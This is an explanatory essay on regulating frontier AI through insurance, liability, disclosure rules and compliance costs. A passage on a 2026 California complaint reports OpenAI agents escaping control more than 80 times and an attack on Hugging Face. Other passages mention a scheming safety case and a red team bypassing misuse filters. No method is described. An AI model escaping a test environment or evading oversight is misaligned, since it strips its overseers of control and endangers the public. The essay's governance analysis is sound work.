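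Insurers also pay for research that no single client would fund. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how American car insurers developed crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags. After laws in the 1910s made employers liable for workplace injuries, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices also improved in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall the insurers caused.

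The evidence on monitoring is more direct. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied American drivers and found that those who let their insurer track their driving became 30 percent safer. These drivers were already safer than average and hoped for a discount. An AI developer with a good record might accept monitoring for a similar discount, but a reckless one would have to be compelled.

### Trout's model

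Insurance can also make a company less careful, since the insurer will pay for part of the damage. This effect, called moral hazard, grows with the amount of cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) presents a model that starts with how careful companies are without insurance, given the law and their own interests. Insurance then reduces care through moral hazard and increases it through the insurer's efforts. Harm falls only if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

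If companies already took the right amount of care, insurance could at best leave that level unchanged. Insurance can improve safety only if companies' incentives are flawed in a way that an insurer is well placed to correct, such as when a company is judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause.

Trout finds several other problems in frontier AI. Companies are racing for market share. Each bears the full cost of its safety research while competitors share the benefits. A disaster at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power's. Founders also tend to be overconfident, and the company most willing to race ahead probably underestimates the danger most.

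Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that helps insurers price and cover AI risk, and so has an interest in the conclusion. Trout did the research before joining AIUC, which did not fund it. The Centre for the Governance of AI was one of the research's supporters.

Studies of pollution insurance fit the model reasonably well. According to Trout, insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance for rare and severe accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, tended to reduce harm.

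### The $20 billion firm with $50 billion of cover

The firm in the liability example has $20 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of doing $200 billion of harm. The precaution that halves this chance costs $400 million a year, but under strict liability it is worth only $100 million a year to the firm.

Now suppose the law requires $50 billion of cover. A fair premium for a 1 percent chance of paying out $50 billion is $500 million a year. If the insurer can measure the risk perfectly, the precaution halves the premium and saves the firm $250 million a year. It also halves the firm's chance of losing its own $20 billion, which is worth another $100 million. The precaution is now worth $350 million to the firm, or 0.5 percent of the combined $70 billion.

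If the insurer charges every firm the same, the precaution doesn't lower the premium and is still worth only $100 million to the firm. For smaller accidents, a flat premium gives the firm less incentive to take precautions than having no insurance. An uninsured firm would pay for a $10 billion accident itself, so halving a 1 percent chance of one is worth $50 million to it, but the same reduction is worth nothing to a firm with $50 billion of flat-rate cover.

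| Yearly value to the firm of halving a 1% risk | $200 billion disaster | $10 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100 million | $50 million |
| $50 billion of cover, premium tracks risk perfectly | $350 million | $50 million |
| $50 billion of cover, flat premium | $100 million | Nothing |

A deductible gives the firm a small incentive to prevent accidents, even under a flat premium. If the firm had to pay the first $2 billion of any loss, preventing the $10 billion accident would be worth $10 million to it.

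The table shows why Trout's case is strongest for catastrophes. When the firm could pay for an accident without insurance, perfect pricing adds nothing and imperfect pricing makes things worse. But even for a catastrophe, with perfect pricing, the precaution would save the firm $50 million less than it costs, so the firm still wouldn't take it. The law would have to require $60 billion of cover just for the firm to break even on the precaution.

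No private market has offered that much coverage. Trout estimates that no company has been able to buy more than $20 billion, even across several policies. If a firm had that much coverage and it were perfectly priced, the precaution would be worth $200 million to the firm, half of what it costs.

### A narrow mandate and a specialised insurer

Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory. In the worse one, many developers and users of AI must carry perhaps $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, and insurers may exclude some of them. Insurers would then compete for customers, charge too little, wait for claims to learn what the risk was, and exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. The largest AI companies would insure themselves through pure captives, insurers owned by the company they cover. A captive has little independence from its parent and no reason to look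 after the rest of the industry.

An insurance mandate would work better if it applied only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would carry at least $2 billion of cover, without the usual exclusions for failures of critical infrastructure or for chemical, biological and nuclear harm. Cover from a captive, an insurer owned by the developer itself, would not count, and the insurer would need a high rating for financial strength.

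Trout expects private insurers to balk at this. People in the industry suggested an annual price of about 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and cover would probably be unavailable much above $500 million. At those rates, if anyone sold it, $2 billion of cover would cost the hypothetical developer $120 million to $200 million a year, or 6 to 10 percent of its revenue.

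The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they didn't, it would threaten to make insurance companies offer cover through a joint pool, at a higher price. Most of the well-known cases of insurers acting as regulators involve mutuals, whose members know the technology, can put pressure on one another, and get back any surplus. A single specialised insurer also keeps the benefit of its safety research. When several insurers compete, one can pay to make a client safer and then lose that client to a cheaper rival, as Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz point out in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Although they are sceptical of regulation by insurance, they accept that specialised insurers can be effective.

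Under a negligence rule, courts compare a developer with the rest of its industry, so a monopoly insurer can keep claims down by keeping the whole industry's standards low. Trout prefers strict liability partly for this reason. A mutual run by the leading developers would also help decide which safeguards a new competitor needed before it could operate.

The required cover is small compared with the risk. In the example, $2 billion of perfectly priced cover would raise the value of the precaution from $100 million to only $110 million. Trout concedes that insurance won't do much about judgment-proofness at the largest companies, whose assets are already enormous. The proposal therefore has to work mainly through the insurer's conditions, inspections and research, which is plausible but much harder to quantify.

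A mutual with a handful of members also cannot spread a very large risk. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of disaster every year, and each buys $50 billion of cover at the fair premium of $500 million a year. Ignoring investment returns, the mutual would need 20 years to collect enough for a single claim, and there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one claim in that time.

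### Nuclear power

American nuclear law deals with this problem by collecting most of the money after an accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when utilities were reluctant to build reactors they couldn't insure. The act made insurance compulsory and capped what an operator could owe, which helped attract private investment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

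US nuclear liability cover has two layers. Reactor owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, up from $450 million before 2024. If an accident costs more, operators owe an equal share of the rest for every large reactor in the country, up to about $158 million per reactor, payable in annual instalments. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 such reactors, which makes the second layer worth about $15 billion. The American Nuclear Society puts the total for both layers at roughly $16.1 billion per accident.

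Every operator therefore stands to lose money from an accident at someone else's plant, and so has good reason to care how other plants are run. The first layer of coverage comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a joint pool that employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges higher premiums to those that score badly. Its scores correlate with the government's safety reports and with a confidential industry index.

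The insurers were also better than the government at estimating the danger. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers closer to the truth, Trout reports. So a shortage of past accidents need not stop an insurer from pricing a risk sensibly, at least when it knows what kind of accident to expect. Insurers did far worse with terrorism. They had been covering it in ordinary policies at no extra charge, and they lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001.

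But nuclear insurers work alongside a powerful licensing authority, so the good record of American reactors doesn't show what insurance would achieve alone. The cap also leaves the worst accidents mostly uncovered, since $16 billion would pay for only 8 percent of a $200 billion disaster. And frontier AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. To raise $50 billion after an accident, five developers would each have to pay $10 billion. The firm in the example would lose half its assets because of another developer's mistake.

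### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to make the market grow. The department hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and reward clients who adopted them, much as fire insurers reward clients who install sprinklers. The market grew, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) finds that it has done little to make computer systems more secure.

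Insurers rely mainly on long questionnaires to assess a company's security. A company can truthfully answer that its staff use two-factor authentication even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Because the answers reveal so little, most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so clients learn that better security won't make their cover cheaper.

Insurers could look more closely, but brokers and clients push for light assessments, and an insurer that asks too many questions may lose business to one that asks fewer. The companies' own records don't help much, because lawyers whom insurers appoint after a security breach sometimes keep investigators' findings out of them. Even the insurer may not learn which defence failed. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers did not predict the jump in ransomware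 claims in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many premiums when it came.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have even more trouble with AI than with cybersecurity, because few AI incidents become public, the technology changes quickly, and there is no consensus on which safeguards work. They would rather governments require reports and audits now. The United States did not pass a general reporting law for cyber incidents at critical infrastructure until 2022, twenty years after California's first data breach law, partly because officials had expected insurers to collect the information.

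Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously, and they agree on a few basic defences to require. Cyber cover is also profitable. In 2017, the year of the costly NotPetya attack, claims came to only 32.4 percent of premiums. Insurers therefore charged enough, but the figure isn't evidence that their clients became safer. Trout accepts that it is also weak evidence of whether insurers can tell careful clients from careless ones.

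Trout's better argument is that crude premiums still discourage risky activity. A firm that has to pay $500 million a year to run a frontier model, however safe the model is, will run it only if it earns more than that. This would slow the race somewhat. But a flat premium works like a tax on frontier AI, and a developer with good filters pays as much as one with bad filters. Schwarcz and Wolff are right that this is a poor substitute for checking the filters.

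### The market in 2026

For now, many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January. The broadest one for general business liability removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition includes any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, so it applies to every frontier model. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

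*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) reports that insurers had filed 4,078 such exclusions by 31 July, counted state by state, and that 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. A filing allows an insurer to add the exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its own. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) thinks it will become clear how widely insurers use the exclusions only as policies come up for renewal.

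An exclusion removes moral hazard because the company again bears the whole loss, but it also ends the insurer's interest in the company's safeguards. Some companies may not notice the exclusion. Erin Kenneally, whose new firm sells risk evidence to underwriters, says many have lost cover for AI without ever having bought a policy for it (interviewed in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

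A smaller group of insurers sells cover made for AI. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has insured against AI models' performance declining over time. Armilla, backed by the Lloyd's market in London, covers harm from false answers, and Coalition covers deepfakes. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the start-up Harbor raised $10 million in October to monitor the AI agents a company runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor's role is close to that of a regulator, but its customers are businesses that use AI, and its policies don't cover the developer of the underlying model.

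The most detailed map of this market is by Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They checked 55 threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions, with three people coding each combination, and sorted the threats into four groups:

- threats that some insurer openly covers, such as false answers and declining performance
- threats that older policies neither name nor exclude, so that a claim would depend on disputed wording
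- threats that insurers now exclude
- threats that ordinary private insurance can't handle well.

Leung and colleagues treat their count of covered threats as an upper limit because the coders worked mostly from insurers' public statements, including marketing. If an insurer's product page listed cover for "hallucination", the coders counted that threat as covered, regardless of the contract's terms.

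The one new problem they identify in the last group is that thousands of companies depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million every year and can plan for that. If all the clients use one model and lose money only when it fails, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year in a hundred. The average yearly payout is the same in both cases, but the insurer may go bankrupt in the second.

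Trout writes that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough insurance for the lawsuits they face, which concern much smaller harms than the catastrophes that experts warn about. Trout also thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure. If the hypothetical developer had to pay for the attack on the hospitals, its insurer could argue that hospitals are critical infrastructure and that the policy therefore doesn't cover the attack.

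### Whether an underwriter could judge a safety case

An underwriter wouldn't ask for a safety case on a small policy, because reviewing it could cost more than the premium. A review as long as the one of Google DeepMind's scheming case would cost $100,000 if each reviewer cost $300,000 a year. Technology companies typically pay 0.3 to 3 percent of the policy limit for professional liability insurance, so a $5 million policy brings in $15,000 to $150,000. On a $2 billion policy, at the prices Trout heard, the same review would cost less than a thousandth of the premium. A specialised insurer with that much at stake would have good reason to demand a safety case and pay people to look for flaws in it.

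The insurer would struggle to turn the result into a price. The $250 million discount in the example depends on telling a 1 percent yearly risk from a 0.5 percent one, and neither safety cases for frontier AI nor the available loss records provide that precision. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, which is a useful start for insuring against deepfakes but not against an attack on a power grid.

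An insurer can set conditions of cover without estimating the probability of a loss, and testing a model costs it far less than testing a reactor would. It could read the hypothetical developer's safety case, see that the hired team beat the filters in 180 hours, and ask why the company then lowered its limit from 200 hours to 150. Unlike the compliance auditor, the insurer stands to lose money if it accepts a bad answer. It could insist on the 200-hour limit, send in its own team every three months, and require the developer to report any serious way around the filters within 72 hours.

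If cover is compulsory, refusing it has the same effect as refusing a licence, except that a private company decides. The law would need to entitle the developer to reasons and an appeal. Conditions on cover can also hurt the victims of an attack. If the developer secretly went back to 150 hours and an attack followed, the insurer could refuse to pay, and the hospitals would have to collect from a company that may not have the money. A mandate should require the insurer to pay the victims first and then recover what it can from the developer.

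## How legal exposure affects what developers write down

Insurers and regulators learn most from the passages of a safety case where the developer admits weaknesses, and so would a lawyer suing it. An honest safety case for the invented model might include this: "A hired team got working attack code past the filters after 180 hours. We do not know how long a criminal group would keep trying." After an attack on the hospitals, those two sentences would do the developer more damage than anything else in the document. The developer's lawyers can foresee this and may advise the safety team to write something vaguer.

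### How a written doubt reaches a court

In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. The main exceptions are confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, and documents a party prepared because it expected a lawsuit. Neither exception covers the underlying facts, so the developer would have to reveal the 180 hours if asked, even if it had first reported them in a letter to its lawyer.

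A safety case would rarely qualify for either exception, because the developer writes it to decide on a release. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court concluded that the bank would have needed a similar one anyway.

Written doubts also matter for punitive damages, which a California jury can award if there is clear and convincing evidence that a company consciously disregarded other people's safety. The claimant has to show that the company knew of the danger, and a warning in the company's own files is often the best evidence of that.

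Regulators use such records too. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also cites the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, and its admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times.

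But he alleges that OpenAI's reassurances were deceptive. By his account, the company told the public that it tested its models under strict control while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He also objects that OpenAI withheld information, answering his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he is right, fewer assurances would have reduced OpenAI's legal exposure, but fewer warnings would not have reduced it much.

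### What investors can sue over

A listed company's shareholders can sue if it misled them about something important. Those who buy in an initial public offering generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion in an offering document can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. For example, "We believe our filters are adequate" might be misleading if the company didn't mention that a team it hired to test them had bypassed them.

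In 2018, Google's staff found a flaw that had exposed users' data on its social network. According to shareholders who later sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, an internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and Alphabet then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court revived much of the suit in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. The memo was damaging because the company's public statements didn't match it.

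Securities law therefore gives companies a reason to publish warnings. Anthropic devoted 90 pages of its October share-offering document to risk, including "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). A long risk section is not necessarily candid, though. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot".

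A safety case needs specific statements, such as a dated record that a particular filter failed. Such statements harm a company more than a general warning that AI may be dangerous, which does little harm because its competitors can all publish the same one.

### Viscusi's mock jurors

In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, estimated what deaths in fuel fires cost the company. He multiplied 500 deaths a year by $200,000 each and divided by 41 million vehicles, which came to about $2.40 per vehicle. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury that had seen his memo ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion to six people burned in a crash. The judge later cut the total to about $1.2 billion.

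The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how jurors react to corporate cost-benefit analyses of safety in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). Nearly 500 adults eligible for jury service each read one version of a case about people who burned to death in cars with a design defect. In some versions the manufacturer had not analysed the risk. In others it had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives that design would save, and had decided against the change. The value it put on a life also varied. Participants said whether they would award punitive damages, and how much.

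Awards tended to be higher when the company had done the analysis, and higher still when it had put a larger value on a life, even though a larger value gives more weight to safety. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, meaning that jurors started from the number they were shown.

These results are limited evidence about safety cases. Participants did not hear witnesses or deliberate with others. The company left the defect in place in every version, so the experiment cannot show how jurors treat a company that records a danger and then fixes it. The experiment also tested only jurors, and nobody has run a comparable one on what engineers write. Exxon partly funded the research behind a 2002 book that included a version of the study. For that reason, the Supreme Court declined to rely on the book when it reviewed a punitive award against Exxon in 2008.

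### Silence or repair

Legal exposure can lead a company to fix a danger or to avoid finding it. Suppose the hospitals would win their $300 million case 40 percent of the time if no document showed that the developer knew its filters were weak. If a document did show this and the developer had not fixed the filters, the hospitals would win 80 percent of the time and collect another $300 million in punitive damages. If the developer had recorded the weakness and bought the $5 million filter from the liability example, the yearly chance of an attack would fall from 4 percent to 1 percent, and the hospitals would win only 20 percent of the time.

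| What the developer does | Calculation | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look for the weakness | 4% × 40% × $300 million | $4.8 million |
| Records it and leaves it | 4% × 80% × $600 million | $19.2 million |
| Records it and fixes it | $5 million + 1% × 20% × $300 million | $5.6 million |

Once the developer has documented the weakness, fixing it costs much less than leaving it, but not testing for it costs the least. A law could make not testing more expensive, for example by requiring the test or by letting courts assume that a missing record would have counted against the developer. If such a law raised the hospitals' chance of winning without a document to 60 percent, not testing would cost the developer $7.2 million a year, more than testing and fixing the weakness.

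The best evidence against a strong chilling effect comes from medicine. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began to tell patients about medical errors and offer them compensation. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no control group, and other changes in Michigan may explain some of the fall, but lawsuits did not surge as hospital lawyers had feared.

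Joanna Schwartz reached a similar conclusion in *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), which drew on interviews and a survey of more than 400 hospital staff. Many hospitals had become more open about errors despite the threat of litigation, and they used lawsuits to learn about errors their own reporting systems had missed.

The comparison with hospitals works best for small AI incidents, because a hospital can afford to settle with one injured patient, but no developer could afford the settlements after a catastrophe. Developers have published damaging facts about themselves, including Anthropic's eleven-month gap in a misuse filter. Fear of legal exposure therefore doesn't stop all disclosure, but outsiders can't tell how much developers leave out.

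### What other industries protect

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration will normally not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation that the pilot reports within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Airlines run similar schemes for their own staff, and courts have disagreed about whether crash victims can obtain those reports.

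American hospitals have stronger legal protection. Under a 2005 law, they can send their analyses of errors to a "patient safety organisation", and claimants generally cannot obtain that material or use it in court. Claimants can still obtain medical records and other original documents. The health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that more than half of general hospitals worked with such an organisation and that nearly all of those found it valuable. The hospitals' own opinion is weak evidence that patients became safer.

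A safe harbour reduces the penalty for a violation but doesn't stop records of it from being used as evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives much of the fine for a company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. The agency can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

| Remedy | What it protects | Cost to victims | Cost to the public |
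|---|---|---|---|
| Protected aviation reports | The person reporting, from some penalties | Small, since accidents are excluded | The regulator gives up some penalties |
| Patient-safety privilege | The hospital's analysis of its errors | They lose the hospital's own account of what went wrong | It sees pooled findings at most |
| Confidential filing | The report, from public view | Small, if a court can still order the company to produce its copy | It has to rely on officials to notice a danger and act |
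| Safe harbour | The company, from some fines or damages | They may lose compensation if it covers damages | Deterrence weakens if the conditions are too easy |

Legal protection for companies that report their own violations seems to work best when they also fear inspection. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that American facilities were more likely to report their environmental violations if regulators had recently taken action against them, and if they got immunity for what they reported. A regulator that offers only protection may therefore receive few reports.

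For frontier AI, the aviation approach would suit near misses, such as a model escaping a test environment without hurting anyone. The developer could send its analysis of the incident to a regulator, and claimants could not use that analysis in court. This protection should not extend to logs, test results or the safety case. Otherwise a company could use its safety case to win approval for a release and then withhold it from the people the release injured.

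### What the frontier laws protect

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public-records requests, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copies. The law also doesn't include fear of being sued among its grounds for redaction.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, adds a broader ground for redaction, protecting a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Most of a safety case is about such mechanisms, so a company could remove the passage on the 180 hours and argue, sometimes correctly, that it would help attackers. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring that the Commerce Department receive an unredacted copy of each redacted publication, whereas SB 53 only requires the developer to keep the removed text for five years.

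Both SB 53 and the bill excuse a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a developer that drew a sensible conclusion from its tests but was wrong. It gives much less protection to a developer that published its conclusion but left out serious doubts its engineers had written down, so the safest course is to publish the doubts too.

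The bill's exception covers only the report that accompanies a new model. In the reports that the largest developers file after each adequacy assessment, the bill penalises any "material misrepresentation or omission", with no stated exception. By including omissions, it penalises a company for leaving out a doubt, which few of the other rules do.

### Kierans and colleagues' documentation scheme

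Kierans and colleagues argue that developers who document more will be safer and face less liability. Under their scheme, the developer records the abilities it intends the model to have and assesses the risks before training begins. During training, it records every ability it discovers, gives outside auditors access to the model's internals, and stops to reassess if something unexpected appears. Each major release gets a safety case that covers any unexpected findings, and an independent safety board can halt the work.

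Standards bodies would write templates for these records and set up outside audits modelled on those for aircraft software. A federal programme would certify companies that comply and cap their liability, as American law does for nuclear operators.

Kierans and colleagues want to prevent what researchers studying the Fukushima disaster called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. They claim that records reduce liability, citing interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records help nuclear operators show that they took care. They do not test the claim on AI developers.

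Viscusi's results are a problem for the templates, which would have companies document "risk trade-off decisions and their rationale". This is close to what his mock jurors punished. The liability cap would reduce that danger for companies, but at the victims' expense, and Kierans and colleagues accept that a cap doesn't make an accident less harmful. Capping only punitive damages, for companies that recorded a risk and took reasonable steps against it, would remove much of the penalty for candour and leave victims their compensation.

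### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff who talk to outside evaluators risk losing their jobs, which is a more immediate risk than a lawsuit. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

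OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, which reports both sides). According to Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company described a pattern of misconduct but published no specifics, and did not link the dismissals to METR.

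Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He also says that talking to METR was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press or going beyond their roles in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. They write that OpenAI was making its rules for the METR investigation as it went along, and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders.

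Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked for this access to be removed, but the IT department failed to act. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. The claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak comes from the three themselves, and no independent evidence for it has appeared. But if employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, the cautious ones will say less, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, which it could do without conceding anything about the dismissals.

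The law gives little protection to employees who speak to outside reviewers. SB 53 protects risk staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to an evaluator like METR. The FRONTIER Act has no section protecting staff who answer an auditor's or assessor's questions.

### Which mechanisms reward an honest doubt

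Capability thresholds tend to penalise developers for admitting doubt, because a developer that says it can't rule out a dangerous ability takes on expensive duties that a more confident one avoids. A licensing authority can have the same effect if it refuses every applicant that admits a weakness. It could encourage candour by approving a narrower release for such applicants and by revoking the licences of companies that hid test results. Requiring developers to file disclosures mostly rewards vagueness, because a vague statement is hard to prove false.

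An insurer can refuse to pay if a developer concealed an important fact in its application, so the developer has a strong reason to be honest, although honesty may raise its premiums. Strict liability also gives developers less reason to stay silent than negligence does, because a written doubt can add punitive damages but doesn't affect whether the developer is liable. The FRONTIER Act rewards recording doubts most directly, but it rewards the assessor rather than the developer, because the assessor's licence is safer if it has reported a weakness.

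If the invented developer wrote down the 180 hours, restored its 200-hour limit and withheld public access until the filters improved, it would be in a reasonable position under most of these mechanisms. If it recorded the figure but kept the 150-hour limit, the good-faith exception would probably not protect it, and no new privilege should protect it either.

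## Compliance costs and the advantage to large developers

Keeping honest records requires engineers, lawyers and test equipment, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Critics of AI regulation therefore warn that safety rules could shield the leading developers from competition. Whether they do, and how much, depends on what kind of costs a rule imposes and which firms bear them.

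### Fixed costs and costs that grow

Fixed compliance costs, such as those of a safety team, lawyers who know the rules and a secure place to run tests, are the same however many models a developer releases. Other costs come with each release, such as hiring a team to attack the model's filters. Some grow with the number of users. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of social media companies, which employ large numbers of content moderators partly to comply with regulation.

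Compliance takes up (F + v × n) / R of a developer's revenue, where F is the yearly fixed cost, v the cost per release, n the number of releases a year and R the yearly revenue. If F is $10 million and v is $1 million, for example, the share is ($10 million + $1 million × n) / R.

| Developer | Revenue | Releases | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $50 million | 1 | $11 million | 22% |
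| Invented developer | $2 billion | 4 | $14 million | 0.7% |
| Market leader | $40 billion | 8 | $18 million | 0.045% |

The leader pays the most, but the start-up pays a share of its revenue almost 500 times as large. Without the fixed cost, the start-up's share would still be 100 times as large, because the leader earns far more from each release.

The mechanisms differ in how much of their cost is fixed:

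| Mechanism | Main fixed cost | What grows | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | One team to write the argument, another to review it | New evidence for each model | Large developers, who can reuse earlier cases |
| Rulebook | Secure servers, a shutdown system | Named tests for each model | Large developers, though a clear list saves small ones legal fees |
| Licence | Staff to deal with the authority | Applications, and sales lost while waiting | Large developers, who can sell older models meanwhile |
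| Filed disclosure | Writing the framework | A report for each model | Large developers slightly, since small ones can borrow from published frameworks |
| Outside audit | The auditor's work to learn how the company operates | Systems and releases to inspect | Large developers, unless the audit shrinks with the firm |
| Liability | Little until someone sues | Damages, which grow with the harm | Often small developers, who have less to lose |
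| Insurance | The premium for any compulsory minimum | Premiums for further cover | Large developers, if the minimum is the same for everyone |

Compulsory insurance could be the hardest on smaller firms. The $2 billion of cover that Trout proposes could cost the hypothetical developer 6 to 10 percent of its revenue, but would cost the market leader only 0.3 to 0.5 percent. Liability weighs less on smaller firms, but for a bad reason. A firm with fewer assets becomes judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it owes) sooner, so it has less reason to be careful.

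Buhl and colleagues accept that safety cases cost developers more than fixed rules do, but expect that frontier companies can afford the extra cost.

### What the published estimates say

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for large models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted stricter rules for these models and used the memo to argue for them. The estimate is based on the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which was tougher than the alternatives then under negotiation and differs from the law the EU adopted.

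It put compliance at about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations, or 1.34 percent of the €61 million needed to build the model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, compliance came to about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of almost €2 billion. The investment grows 33-fold while the compliance cost less than doubles, partly because documentation and quality management cost a flat €360,000. That is 0.59 percent of the smaller investment and 0.02 percent of the larger.

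The memo's estimate rested on some cautious assumptions, including San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation after a failed first one, but it allowed only about €410,000 for all outside evaluation of the largest model. METR has since spent roughly six person-months studying the speed of Anthropic's research alone, and the review of Google DeepMind's scheming case took four. If the memo's total were a tenth of the true figure, compliance would still cost less than 1 percent of the largest model's budget but more than 10 percent of the smallest model's.

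American figures cover a much lighter duty. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that frontier developers report to it every quarter. The department expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year in all, or 333 hours per company if 15 companies had to respond, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Three business groups, the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), objected that the estimate was far too low.

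Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours light regulation. He asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and they estimated that compliance would take between 280 and 1,140 hours in the first year. The method is weak, as he partly concedes, but official estimates are not much better. A 2018 government review found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. The dispute hardly matters for a frontier developer, because 1,140 hours at $400 an hour would cost $456,000, about 0.02 percent of the hypothetical developer's yearly revenue.

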